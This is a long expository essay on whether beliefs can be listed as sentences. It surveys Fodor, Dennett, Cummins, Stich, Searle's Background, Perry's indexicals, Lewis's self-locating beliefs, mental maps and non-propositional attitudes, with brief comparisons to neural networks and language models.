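Fodor replied to Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He granted that a person can have a belief without having a formula for it in her head. But some beliefs take part in reasoning, as when Ruth thinks that it will rain, concludes that she needs her umbrella, and picks it up. Fodor insisted that for a thought to play a part in such a process, a representation of what she thinks must occur and do the causing. He accepted that the rules of the process need not appear as formulas, since an engineer can build them into a machine, but he held that the data they operate on must be explicit. On this view, the chess program's habit with its queen would be part of how it thinks rather than one of its thoughts.

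This concedes the point of Carroll's dialogue, that something must apply the rules without reading them. It is also more modest than a claim Dennett had quoted from the 1975 book, that organisms differ from other things because representations of the rules they follow help to cause their behaviour.

Dennett had already objected to inferring inner formulas from successful prediction. Suppose hamsters made decisions as if they were calculating probabilities correctly. An observer could predict their decisions by doing the calculations on paper, but it would not follow that a hamster's brain contains symbols for the lines of the calculation, and Dennett said he utterly disbelieved that it must. Fodor's case therefore needs evidence about how particular brains and machines work, in addition to the fact that beliefs cause actions.

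The philosopher Robert Cummins looked more closely at how the chess program might have come by its habit. In the dullest case he considers, it simply writes itself the goal of moving the queen during the game, although no such goal appears in its code. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, sets this case aside and describes others in which it never does so:

- The program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only when it finds no acceptable move with the others. Its designers made it favour aggressive moves, with later stages of the game in mind. Few opening moves are aggressive, so it turns to the queen too soon.
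- The program tries to control the centre of the board with poor tactics. Good opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights. If anyone has the goal of bringing the queen out, it is the opponent.
- The program contains the instruction to move the queen early and carries it out, but has no access to the instruction as a piece of information.

Even in the last case, Cummins denies that the program believes it should move its queen early, and attributes that belief to the programmer. The program follows the instruction much as a rubber band follows the rule "if pulled, stretch". He thinks a representation is a belief only if it can be used as a premise in reasoning and revised in light of evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand meets the first condition, and meets the second if the program can learn.

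Cummins's cases also show a weakness in attributing goals from behaviour. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" predicts the play of all these programs well against strong opponents. Against a weak opponent, the program with poor tactics may not bring its queen out early, while the program with the instruction still will. Two systems can therefore get the same entry on a list and yet behave differently in situations that whoever wrote the list never saw.

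Stephen Stich had drawn a related distinction in 1978, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, where "subdoxastic" means below the level of belief. Stich observed that people can usually report their beliefs when asked, and can combine almost any belief with almost any other to reach a conclusion. They often can't do either with the states that guide perception or speech. Suppose the part of Ruth's mind that handles grammar stores a certain rule, and Ruth has read that if English has this rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. She does not conclude that he is mistaken, because she cannot use the stored rule as a premise.

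Vision provides similar cases. Psychologists explain how people see depth partly by texture gradients, the way textures become finer with distance, but when Dennett asked himself what he believed about these gradients, he could think of nothing. Like the cyclist's rule for staying upright, such states belong only on the expressible list, though it would be wrong to call them beliefs. The line is not always sharp. Dennett mentions a child who can do sums and has clearly grasped that 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 give the same answer, but who cannot state or understand the general principle.

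### Sixteen propositions in one network

Fodor and Dennett disagreed about whether every belief needs its own formula. In the 1980s researchers revived connectionist programs, the ancestors of today's language models, in which perhaps no belief has its own formula. These programs consist of simple units joined by weighted connections. A unit adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes on a signal that depends on the total.

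In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that certain connectionist hypotheses about the mind, if right, amount to a scientific revolution. "Folk psychology" is the ordinary practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. They argued that if human memory works like the networks in these hypotheses, then eliminativism, the view that there are no such states, is probably true.

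They began with what they thought ordinary explanations assume. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is no longer running. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. According to common sense, he might have used only one, even though he held both. This requires beliefs to be separate states, each with its own content and able to affect his reasoning without the others. They called this assumption propositional modularity.

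They then trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, such as that dogs have fur. It had sixteen input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit. Each proposition was entered as sixteen binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate. An output close to 1 meant "true" and one close to 0 meant "false". Training started from arbitrary weights. Backpropagation compared each output with the right answer, calculated how much each weight had contributed to the error, and adjusted all the weights slightly. After many repetitions the network judged all sixteen propositions correctly.

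If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, such a network has 68 connections (16 × 4 + 4). Many of them contribute to its answer about dogs and fur, and each of those also contributes to other answers. So nobody can point to the part that stores "dogs have fur", or remove it without affecting those other answers. For the same reason, it makes no sense to ask whether the network used that piece of information rather than another to reach an answer, although one can ask this about Clouseau's two beliefs.

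The three philosophers trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, that fish have eggs. Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, not just in a part that dealt with eggs. Both networks correctly classify "dogs have fur" as true, but they seem to share no physical feature that explains why. Countless other networks could do the same with different weights. Common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in some psychologically important way. If the connectionist hypothesis is right, these people might be alike only in the answers they give. In a later exchange with the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich restated the conclusion as the claim that certain connectionist models of memory are incompatible with the common-sense conception of attitudes such as belief.

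Clark thought that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for beliefs at the wrong level. When a network processes a sentence, the sentence produces a pattern of activity in its middle units, and related sentences often produce similar patterns. Two networks with quite different weights can therefore still have in common how they group sentences. But the pattern for "dogs have fur" disappears when the network processes the next sentence. Such patterns might be occurrent beliefs, but Ruth's belief about the rain lasts through her meeting. Ramsey and colleagues had anticipated Clark's reply and added that a disposition to produce the pattern is not a separate state that could act on its own.

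Other defenders of ordinary belief denied that beliefs must correspond to parts of a network. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that tables exist even though quantum physics does not vindicate the everyday idea of a table. Radu Bogdan holds that common-sense psychology is a practice people developed for recording and sharing information about one another, and was never a theory of the mind's internal design. Such a practice can work whatever that design turns out to be.

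Dennett's account gives the same result. He had imagined a robot whose program copies a woman's mental processes exactly, and another whose program computes the same responses in a different way. He said that if the woman believes something, so do both robots, because attributing the belief to them predicts their actions equally well. Differences in the weights of two networks would matter no more than differences in the robots' programs. This preserves the idea that people have beliefs, but it makes Clouseau's case harder to explain. If he would have accused the butler with either belief alone, his behaviour may never show which one he used. An interpretationist may have to say that there is sometimes no fact about which belief a person acted on, which many people find as hard to accept as the same verdict about Sam.

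The sixteen-proposition network shows that a system can store information without a separate part for each item. It is weak evidence about brains, or about networks billions of times larger, which might have such parts. Researchers have since looked for such parts in language models by trying to change a single fact and leave everything else as it was. In 1975, Dennett gave a reason to expect this to be difficult even where the parts exist. In his example, a neurologist rewires an only child called Tom so that he says "I have an older brother living in Cleveland." When a friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may be astonished at what he has just said and take it back, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Either way, the neurologist has failed to give him the belief. Dennett thought that to succeed, she would also have to wire in indefinitely many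 other beliefs.

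## Searle's argument that beliefs rest on abilities that are not beliefs (1983 to 1997)

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, agreed with Dennett that beliefs come in large groups. But he argued that beliefs also depend on abilities, such as knowing how to walk or use a table, which are not beliefs and which no number of further beliefs could replace.

### Running for President

In *The Background*, a chapter of his book *Intentionality* (1983), Searle describes a man who forms the intention to run for President of the United States. The man would normally believe that the United States is a republic with periodic elections in which the candidates of two major parties compete. He would also want his party to nominate him and people to work for his candidacy and vote for him. Perhaps he could lack any one of these beliefs and desires, but without some such collection, nothing in his head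 would count as an intention to run for President. Searle calls this collection the Network.

Elsewhere in the book, Searle imagines a Pleistocene hunter-gatherer whose brain happens to enter exactly the state Jimmy Carter's was in when Carter first wanted to be President (recounted in Jafarov 2019, *Intentionality and Perception*). The hunter-gatherer even utters the sounds "I want to run for the Presidency of the United States". Searle denies that the hunter-gatherer wants to run for President, because he has no beliefs about republics or votes.

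This does not yet count against a list, because a complete list of Carter's attitudes would include his beliefs about elections as well as his ambition. But it means nobody can check the entries one at a time. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John (1932–)* (1998) describes the Network as a mainstream idea in philosophy, though not beyond dispute.

Searle thought that anyone who tried to write out the whole Network would fail. Most of it is unconscious, and he saw no way to divide it into individual beliefs that could be counted. They would also soon reach propositions such as "elections take place on the surface of the earth" and "the things people walk on are generally solid", which seemed to Searle too fundamental to be beliefs, even unconscious ones. He said that he had the ability to write on his desk and stack books on it, and that he did not also think unconsciously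 that it would resist his hand, though he would have been surprised if it had not.

Searle called the abilities that beliefs rest on the Background. Some are common to all people, and others belong to a particular culture. A reader may be puzzled by the customs at a dinner party in Proust, but can take for granted that the guests do not stuff the food in their ears.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle tells of a visiting philosopher who attended seminars at Berkeley on the Background and remained unconvinced until a small earthquake struck. The visitor then realised that he had never believed, or even supposed, that the earth does not move, but had taken it for granted. Searle says that someone can be committed to a proposition in this way, in that denying it would be inconsistent with his behaviour, and still have no belief about it.

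The earthquake resembles Audi's example of the woman who doesn't notice that she is shouting. If an interviewer asks Carter whether the ground is solid, he will say yes, so the sentence will be on the elicitable list whether or not he believed it beforehand. Jafarov, drawing on the philosopher Barry Stroud, sees no reason to deny that he believed it. Carter has the concepts of ground and solidity and can combine them, and being able to walk on the ground does not prevent him from also believing that it is solid. If that is right, these propositions belong in the Network after all, and the compiler's only problem is that there are too many of them.

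Searle had four other arguments for the Background, and they do not all threaten the same kind of list.

### Cutting grass and cutting cake

Searle argues that "cut" has the same literal meaning in "Cut the grass" and "Cut the cake," although stabbing the grass with a knife would not obey the first order and running over the cake with a lawn mower would not obey the second. One can say that General Electric has invented a device that will cut grass, cake, cloth and skin, but adding "and salaries" makes the sentence sound like a bad joke, because people cut salaries only in a figurative sense. What counts as obeying an order to cut something must therefore depend on more than the meaning of the word. Searle thinks it depends on what people know how to do with lawns and cakes. *The Limits of Expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) describes a situation in which people slice grass into strips and sell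 it to customers who want a lawn in a hurry, where using a mower would be the wrong way to obey "Cut the grass."

Searle argues that saying more cannot rule out every misunderstanding. He considers a customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes and takes for granted that it won't arrive at his house, or encased in concrete, or spread over his head. The customer could add each of these conditions to the order, but the additions would never end, and the waiter could misunderstand each of them too.

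Adding a context to each sentence, as Lewis's format does, would not solve the problem. Searle argues that even when the speaker, time and place are fixed, the words "Ruth wants the grass cut" do not determine what would satisfy her.

The philosopher Emma Borg, whom Jafarov quotes, thinks the meanings of words determine more than Searle allowed. Searle had claimed that people cannot interpret sentences such as "Bill cut the sun", although they know every word. Borg replies that a competent speaker knows exactly when this sentence is true, namely when Bill stands in the cutting relation to the sun. It would be true if he managed to sever the sun, and false if he had no effect on it. Searle considered a similar proposal, that "cut" means the same thing however the cutting is done, and people merely expect grass to be cut one way and cake another. On this view, the right response to "Go cut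 that mountain" is "How do you want me to cut it?" Searle answered that people can't apply the word at all without some assumptions, for example that some objects are solid and an instrument can penetrate them by pressure. This assumption is not part of the meaning of "cut", because the meaning did not change when engineers introduced lasers that cut.

Recanati accepts much of what Searle says about sentences but objects to extending it to beliefs and desires. The same sentence, "Cut the grass", can require mowing in one case and slicing in another. But an order to mow and an order to slice are different orders. Likewise, wanting the grass mowed and wanting it sliced are different desires, not a single desire that changes with the Background. If Recanati is right, the words on the list are indefinite in a way that Ruth's desire is not.

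All three lists consist of sentences, so Searle's argument, if it works, applies to each of them, including the expressible list. No entry would by itself determine what would make Ruth's belief true or satisfy her desire, and a reader would need some abilities to interpret it. However, the argument does not identify a belief or desire that every list must omit. Recanati points out that even if the argument is right, people might be able to state each assumption, though not all of them at once. If Ruth's neighbour seems likely to slice the lawn, she can tell him to mow it. Ideal questioning could remove such doubts as they arose, provided that the questioner shared enough of Ruth's abilities to understand her answers.

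### Lukewarm receptions

Some metaphors rely on a likeness, as when we call snow a white blanket because both cover things. Searle observed that others, such as "a lukewarm reception", do not seem to. He saw no literal similarity between such a reception and lukewarm water, yet people understand the phrase immediately. He concluded that they use no underlying rule and have only what he called "the sheer ability to make certain associations".

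At most, this would show that people understand some expressions without having beliefs about how to understand them. If an interviewer asked people for the rule behind "lukewarm reception", they would give no answer or invent one, so the elicitable list would leave out what produces the understanding. It would still include the resulting interpretation, since anyone can explain that the hosts were unenthusiastic. An observer could write down both that interpretation and the fact that people are able to reach it, so the argument does not show that the expressible list is incomplete.

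The argument also depends on no rule existing, but Searle could report only that he had not found one. The soybean experiment showed that there can be good rules an expert cannot state.

### Learning to ski

A beginner on skis follows instructions. Searle thought that with practice the instructions become progressively irrelevant, until the expert's trained body responds to changes in the slope without them. He rejected a view he attributed to cognitive scientists, that practice makes the instructions unconscious and the expert still follows them through rapid calculations she is not aware of.

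If Searle is right, even the elicitable list can be misleading about why a person acts as she does. An expert skier may sincerely recite and believe the instructions her teacher gave her years ago, although they no longer guide her. The Dreyfus brothers said much the same of the specialists whose knowledge was used to build expert systems. The expressible list could record that she once followed the rules and now skis without them. It could also include a physicist's description of her turns, as Polanyi's formula describes cycling.

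Watching the skier will not show whether Searle is right, because someone who followed the rules unconsciously and very fast might ski the same way. The answer depends on what happens in her nervous system, which Searle's description of what skiing is like does not establish. He had another reason for rejecting unconscious rules that does not depend on skiing.

### The regress

Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that a picture of a man walking uphill could equally be a picture of a man sliding backwards downhill. If someone draws an arrow to show which way the man is going, people must still know how to read the arrow. Searle thinks that intentional states, like the picture, never determine their own interpretation.

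Suppose Ruth always needed a second belief about how to apply a first. She would then need a third belief to apply the second, and so on, but her mind is too limited to hold an endless series. She must therefore be able to apply some beliefs without consulting others. Searle concluded from this regress, which resembles Ryle's, that beliefs depend on capacities that represent nothing.

This is the most secure of the four arguments. Jafarov rejects the argument from "cut" but accepts this one, with the reservation that it doesn't show that the capacities help determine what would make a belief true. The argument applies to every list, including the expressible one, because adding entries cannot supply the ability to use them. But it leaves open what kind of capacity is needed. McCarthy's deduction routine would be enough, although it contains no information about desks, lawns or skiing. The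 regress therefore doesn't support the idea that the capacities must be rich, bodily or human. It also doesn't show that a list cannot name all of Ruth's beliefs.

### Beyer's objection

In 1997 the philosopher Christian Beyer argued that Searle's four arguments show at most that intentional states have contents and belong to a Network. He also questioned whether someone who traced the connections in the Network would ever reach a bedrock of abilities. He proposed reading the Background as a claim about the causal preconditions of human thought in the nervous system, rather than about the logical properties of intentional states.

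The preconditions of a thought are easy to confuse with its content, because a person cannot have the thought without them. Carter could not have wanted to be President without oxygen reaching his brain, but oxygen was no part of what he wanted. On Beyer's reading, the ability to walk on solid ground would be a similar precondition.

Beyer also criticised the argument from literal meaning. In 1983 Searle had used "open" where he later used "cut", and said that the word marks different truth conditions in "Tom opened the door" and "The surgeon opened the wound". Beyer replied, in a passage Jafarov quotes, that only whole sentences mark truth conditions, and that these two differ because they combine "opened" with different words. This explains the door and wound sentences well, but not why "Cut the grass" requires mowing in a garden and slicing at a turf farm, since the words are identical.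 A defender of Beyer can explain this difference by beliefs in the Network, such as the turf farmers' belief that their customers want strips of grass.

If Beyer is right, the Background is a much weaker objection to the list claim. Whatever helps determine what Ruth's belief is about would itself be a belief or another intentional state, and could in principle have its own entry. The list might never end, but it would not leave out anything of a different kind, although something would still have to use the entries.

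The abilities that Searle calls the Background are hard to classify. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an oddity that the Background is not intentional and yet involves some kind of stance towards the world. For example, taking the floor to be solid looks very much like representing it as solid.

### Searle gives up the inventory

By 1992 Searle had trouble saying where the Network stopped and the Background began. He had counted his belief that George Bush was President as part of the Network, and his taking objects to be solid as part of the Background, but it was unclear where to put the belief that Bush wore underwear or that he had two ears. Searle decided that the question rested on the mistaken idea that the mind contains an inventory of mental states, some conscious and some unconscious.

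Searle argues that memory is a mechanism that uses past experience to generate present thoughts and actions, not a filing cabinet of propositions and images. People say that a man called Jones believes Bush is President even when he is asleep, which encourages the idea that the belief is stored in his brain while he sleeps. According to Searle, Jones's brain contains only a structure of neurons that enables him to think that Bush is President when he gets around to it.

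The Network therefore became the part of the Background that people describe by the conscious thoughts it can produce. Searle had said that having a belief requires having many other beliefs. He now said that having a conscious thought requires the capacity to have many others, and that these thoughts need further capacities for their application. He also denied that a person can have intentional states that they could never become conscious of. On this view, the grammatical rule in Stich's example would be a fact about Ruth's neurons, not her mind.

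Anyone who accepts this revision can no longer expect to copy out a list that already exists in the head. A list can still correctly record that Jones believes Bush is President, but the entry describes something he is able to think. This makes the elicitable list harder to define, because if a dispositional belief is a capacity to produce a conscious thought, Ruth's unworked sum differs from her belief about the rain mainly in how she would reach the answer.

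Searle also held that the Background can be described. He pointed out that the words "the Background" represent it perfectly well, and that one can write a book about it. But one cannot make it explicit as one makes a belief explicit, by giving a sentence with the same content. "Water is wet" gives the content of the belief that water is wet, but an ability to swim has no content for a sentence to give. The expressible list can therefore include "Ruth can swim", but that entry does not have the form of an attitude to a proposition.

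Beyer thought that Searle had now adopted the causal reading without explaining why. The revision depends heavily on Searle's view that consciousness is all that actually occurs in the mind apart from neurophysiology. Dennett (1993), in his review of Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, called Searle's view of consciousness "highly idiosyncratic". Jafarov objects that Searle's account leaves out too much of the body, since the ability to speak requires a tongue and a mouth as well as neurons.

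### Whether weights could be a Background

Richard Rorty reviewed Searle's 1983 book in the London Review of Books and took him to hold that computers cannot have intentional states because they have no Background. Rorty thought that functionalists, who hold that having beliefs depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, could adopt Searle's whole theory and still attribute beliefs to computers. Searle had even admitted that some biologically primitive intentional states might need no Background. Rorty also doubted that it mattered much whether "the thermostat believes it has gotten too cold in this room" is literally true or a metaphor, since both sides were materialists. More generally, he suspected that philosophers had invented the gap between mind and world that theories like Searle's were meant to bridge.

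The weights of a trained neural network fit part of Searle's description of the Background. The program applies them without looking up a rule about how to use them, which is enough to stop the regress. The weights also result from past training and generate present output, much as Searle says of memory. In 1994, the philosopher Dan Lloyd explored the related idea that connectionist networks could help explain an unconscious made up of dispositions.

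Chalmers, however, assigns a language model's dispositional beliefs to its weights, so the same weights might have to serve as both Network and Background. That would have been a problem for Searle's 1983 account, but it fits the 1992 version well, because there the Network is only one way of describing the Background. It also fits the small neural network that judged propositions about dogs and fish.

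The comparison is weakest for bodily skill. A model can answer that one mows a lawn and slices a cake, but Searle judges whether someone has understood an order by what they do, and a program that only produces text doesn't mow or slice anything. This matters if the Background must include human-like practical abilities, but none of the four arguments shows that it must. The weights could stop the regress, and perhaps also settle which sense of "cut" a text calls for.

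### Why Searle denies that programs have beliefs

Searle denied that a program can have a mind because of how programs handle meaning, not because they lack skills. In 1980, in what became known as the Chinese room, he imagined carrying out by hand every step of a program for understanding Chinese. He could do this without understanding a word of the language, because the steps deal with symbols only by their form. If running the program does not make him understand Chinese, he argued, running it cannot by itself make a computer understand Chinese either. On his account, programs consist of formal operations, or syntax, whereas thoughts have content, or semantics, and syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

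The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese as a whole. Searle answered that the man could memorise the entire program and still not understand Chinese. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance could still credit the system with beliefs.

In 1992 Searle added that even syntax is not a physical feature of a machine. Voltages count as ones and zeros only because somebody treats them that way. On the usual textbook definition, he said, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern of moving molecules in it matched the program's structure. He accepted that a stricter definition, requiring the right causes and effects, could exclude the wall, but he thought that calling any physical process a computation would still depend on an outside interpreter. By the same reasoning, nobody could discover sentences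 in a brain that no one uses as sentences, so he called Fodor's language of thought incoherent. He did accept that a computer could simulate a brain, just as it can simulate the weather.

If this denial is correct, every list of a language model's beliefs should be empty, including the list of those it can state, however well the model answers questions. But that would not show that a list can't capture beliefs in general. Someone could accept the Chinese room argument and still think that a long enough list names every belief a human being has. A person who rejects the argument and credits programs with beliefs could also agree that both people and programs need abilities that no list supplies. The man in the room can walk, eat and use a table, and has the rest of the ordinary human Background, but he still does not understand the Chinese symbols.

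## Thoughts that sentences fit badly (1979 to 2018)

A more direct objection to the list claim than Searle's is that the contents of some states fit into sentences badly or not at all. The best-known example, surprisingly, is a belief that any small child can put into words.

### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper whose torn sack was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time he went round. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it.

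Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he came to believe something new, which he would have expressed as "I am making a mess." It is hard to say which proposition this was. The sentence alone does not settle it, since it would have been false if another shopper had said it. The new belief does not seem to be that John Perry was making a mess, because he could have believed that and kept walking if he had forgotten that he was John Perry.

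A longer description does not solve the problem. Perry tries "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi". Believing that this person was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was this person, which brings back the "I". The description might also not have fitted him. He could have shaved, gone to a different store and forgotten both, and he would still have been right that he was making a mess.

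Another proposal is that Perry came to believe something about a particular man, no matter how he was thinking of that man. Perry replies by imagining that he sees a man with a torn sack in a mirror at the end of the aisle, fails to recognise himself, points, and says "He is making a mess." He now believes of John Perry that he is making a mess, and he speeds up to catch the man he saw.

Times and places raise the same difficulty. A professor knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon. He sits in his office until noon, then gets up. He has learned nothing new about the schedule, but he has come to believe that the meeting starts *now*. Two lost campers could agree on every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are looking at.

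Perry solves this by separating what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, and it leads them all to look in their carts. But each of them believes something different, because each belief is about a different person. The professor believes the same thing about noon all day, but his state changes as the meeting approaches, begins and ends, so he prepares for it, then hurries to it or apologises for missing it.

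This causes trouble for the format Lewis proposed in 1974, in which each entry gives the proposition that a sentence expresses in its context. When the professor says "The meeting starts now" at noon, he says something about noon that he already believed at nine. A list of the propositions he believed could therefore stay the same when he stood up, even though a list of the sentences he was ready to say would change. Self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who or where one is or what time it is, are thus a problem for a list of propositions in the strict sense, but not for a list of sentences, as long as the compiler keeps words like "I" and "now" and remembers whose list it is.

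Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2013 that "I" is not special in this way. Someone who longs to meet Mark Twain may stay in his chair when he hears that Samuel Clemens is next door. Replacing one name with another often ruins an explanation of what somebody did, and Perry's shopper may be just one more example. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that there are, in the sense he originally meant. An example of Lewis's is harder to explain as a confusion of names.

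### Two gods

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and so know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, perhaps because each sees the whole world equally well and can't tell where he is seeing it from. If one found out, he would know more, even though he already knew every true proposition. Lewis concludes that some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions.

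On Lewis's account, the god would come to ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Lewis treats all belief this way. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. This makes ordinary beliefs a special case of self-locating ones.

An opponent could say that the gods are ignorant of a proposition. Perhaps there is another possible world exactly like theirs except that the gods have changed places, and neither god knows which of these worlds is his. Lewis replies that telling a god which world is his would not help, because that world still contains two mountains and he could be on either. The opponent would do better to deny that such gods are possible, but people are often ignorant in a similar way. Lewis borrows from Perry the case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library.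 Lingens can read his own biography and a detailed account of the library and still not know who or where he is.

Lewis and Perry disagree about how to describe a madman called Heimson who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume. Perry can say Heimson and Hume are in the same state but believe different things. Lewis says they believe the same thing, and that Hume is right and Heimson wrong. He wants to describe beliefs by what is in people's heads and affects their behaviour, and Heimson's head might match Hume's in every relevant respect. The disagreement makes little difference to anyone compiling a list, since both men get the entry "I am Hume".

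Goals can be self-locating too. Lingens wants to get out of the library, and his goal would not be met if other lost readers got out and he didn't. The entry "wants lost readers to get out" would therefore give him the wrong goal. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis warned readers about his 1974 paper on Karl, partly because he had not yet appreciated the role of self-locating contents when he wrote it.

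### That shade

The exact grey of the sky that made Ruth think of rain is a different kind of problem. She sees a specific shade but forms the much less specific belief that the sky is grey. Gareth Evans, whose book *The Varieties of Reference* appeared in 1982 after his death, doubted that people have as many concepts of colour as there are shades they can tell apart. Common estimates put the number of distinguishable colours at a million or more, and few people could name even a hundred. Evans held that perception has non-conceptual content, meaning an experience can present the world in a certain way even if the person lacks the concepts needed to describe it.

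Evans also distinguished how things look from what people believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. A complete list of that person's beliefs could therefore leave out how the lines look. But the list claim also covers perceptions, because they are intentional states.

John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that Ruth can look at the sky and think that it is *that shade*. Her thought is as specific as what she sees, because the sky in front of her determines which shade the words refer to. McDowell added that she must be able to keep the shade in mind for at least a short time after she looks away, or it would be doubtful that she had a concept of it.

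The requirement about memory makes his reply vulnerable. Suppose Ruth can just distinguish two greys on a paint chart when they are side by side. If a friend hides the chart and shows her one of them a minute later, she may not recognise which one it is. McDowell could require her to remember the shade for only a second or two, but then having the concept would be hardly more than seeing the colour. Richard Heck raised another difficulty in 2000. If the sky looks slightly greener to Ruth than it is, "that shade" seems to pick out the sky's actual colour, but the description needs to capture the colour it appears to have.

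The written sentence "The sky is that shade" is useless to a reader who did not see the sky. Someone compiling the list could attach a paint sample or specify the colour numerically to any desired precision. Ruth could not have produced the numbers, but with a good enough chart she could point to the matching sample. So the elicitable list can include her grey if pointing counts as stating, and the expressible list can include it whether or not it does. Neither the numbers nor the sample would describe how the grey looked to her, though the sample would show it to anyone with similar eyesight.

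### Moving a mountain

The difficulty so far has been finding the right words for one belief, but if beliefs are like maps, it is unclear what counts as one belief. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had called belief a map by which we steer, and several others took up the comparison as an alternative to Fodor's sentences in the head.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a mountain to illustrate the difference between storing beliefs as a map and storing them as sentences. Moving the mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction from it to an oasis. But if a system stores sentences and replaces "The peak is 15 km north of the river" with "The peak is 20 km north of the river", its other sentences stay the same until it works out the consequences. People seem to adjust many beliefs at once without making so many inferences, which counts in favour of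 maps.

Suppose a map shows fifty places. It represents 1,225 distances, one for each pair, and moving one place will usually change forty-nine of them. It will also change directions and facts such as which of two towns is nearer the mountain. It would be arbitrary to say that the map's owner had changed one belief, or forty-nine, or several hundred. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson made this point in 1996, in a passage that Blumson quotes in *Mental Maps*. They observe that a map can be cut into jigsaw pieces in many different ways, and that there is no reason to treat the pieces from any one of them as the map's basic parts.

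Lewis drew a similar conclusion about minds. He thought that content belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs and desires. He was a realist about such systems but was not committed to separately stored pieces in the head. If he is right, Inspector Clouseau may have no separate belief about the hotel that could have effects without his belief about the train.

Comparing beliefs to maps also has problems. People hold inconsistent beliefs, but a single map can't put a mountain in two places, so an inconsistent person would need several maps and some way of relating them. Maps are also bad at leaving things open. The sentence "There are some lakes east of the mountain" doesn't specify how many lakes there are, but someone drawing them on a map has to draw a particular number in particular places. Some human beliefs may be map-like, but probably not all of them are.

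Philosophers also disagree about how different maps and sentences are. Blumson argues that they share the structure Fodor was trying to explain. Parts of a map can recur in other maps, as words recur in sentences, and a simple rule can give meaning to endlessly many maps. For example, once a reader knows the height of one contour line and whether the ground is rising or falling, each further line changes the height by a fixed amount. In *Thinking with maps* (2007), Elisabeth Camp complained that philosophers of mind concentrate on language and neglect the maps, charts and diagrams that people use all the time. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (2018), Camp argues that maps lack the structure of propositions. Propositions combine a few discrete parts that play unequal roles, as a subject and a predicate do. Almost any part can combine with some other, and the result can become part of a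 larger proposition, as "Ruth is wet" does in "Tom doubts that Ruth is wet." On a map, every element is related to all the others at once and none ranks above the rest. Camp still accepts that many maps have a precise semantics and logic.

A list can still reproduce the map. Fifty sentences giving the coordinates of the fifty places would do it, and an expressible list could contain them. The owner of a mental map probably couldn't state the coordinates, though an interviewer could work out something close to them by asking which places are nearer to which. But the entries would be the compiler's way of cutting up the map, and no entry need correspond to a separate state of the person. Whatever used the list would also have to work out the forty-nine new distances, which the map gives for free. (Researchers have since reported map-like geometric representations inside language models.)

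### Loving Nancy

Grzankowski and Montague, in *Non-Propositional Intentionality* (2018), discuss attitudes that don't seem to involve propositions. Mary loves Nancy, contemplates the sky and seeks the fountain of youth. The object of each verb is a person or thing, where a report of belief would have a proposition. They say that almost all recent philosophers have assumed that intentional states are propositional. Franz Brentano, who revived the study of intentionality in 1874, thought that none of them are. He held that even believing that there are dogs is accepting dogs, not a proposition about them.

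Defenders of propositions usually paraphrase a desire for a thing as a desire that something be the case. W. V. Quine suggested in 1956 that "Mary wants a sloop" means that Mary wants it to be the case that she has a sloop, and that a man hunting a lion is striving that he find one. This explains how Mary can want a sloop without wanting a particular one. Lewis added that a full sentence makes clear whether someone who says "I want a cat" wants the company of a cat or legal ownership of one.

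Love is harder to paraphrase. If Ruth loves her brother, she probably wants him to be happy, hopes to see him soon and believes he is kind. But a conscientious nurse could want, hope and believe the same things without loving him, and Ruth might still love him after she stopped believing he was kind. It also makes little sense to ask whether her love is true, as a belief can be, or satisfied, as a desire can be.

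Some fears also don't correspond to any obvious proposition. Ruth may fear that the dog next door will bite the postman without being afraid of the dog, or she may be afraid of the dog even though she is certain that it won't bite. A defender of propositions can say that in the second case she believes, at some level, that the dog is dangerous. That may be true of some people, but the defender needs a suitable proposition in every case, and insisting that one must exist doesn't help anyone write it on the list.

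A report of this kind can mention only a thing even when the thought it describes is a whole proposition. Mark Sainsbury, whose view Grzankowski and Montague describe, points out that "Galileo is thinking of the number seven" can be true because Galileo is thinking that seven is prime. The case for attitudes to things therefore has to rest on what love and fear are like rather than on grammar, as it does in the example of Ruth and the dog.

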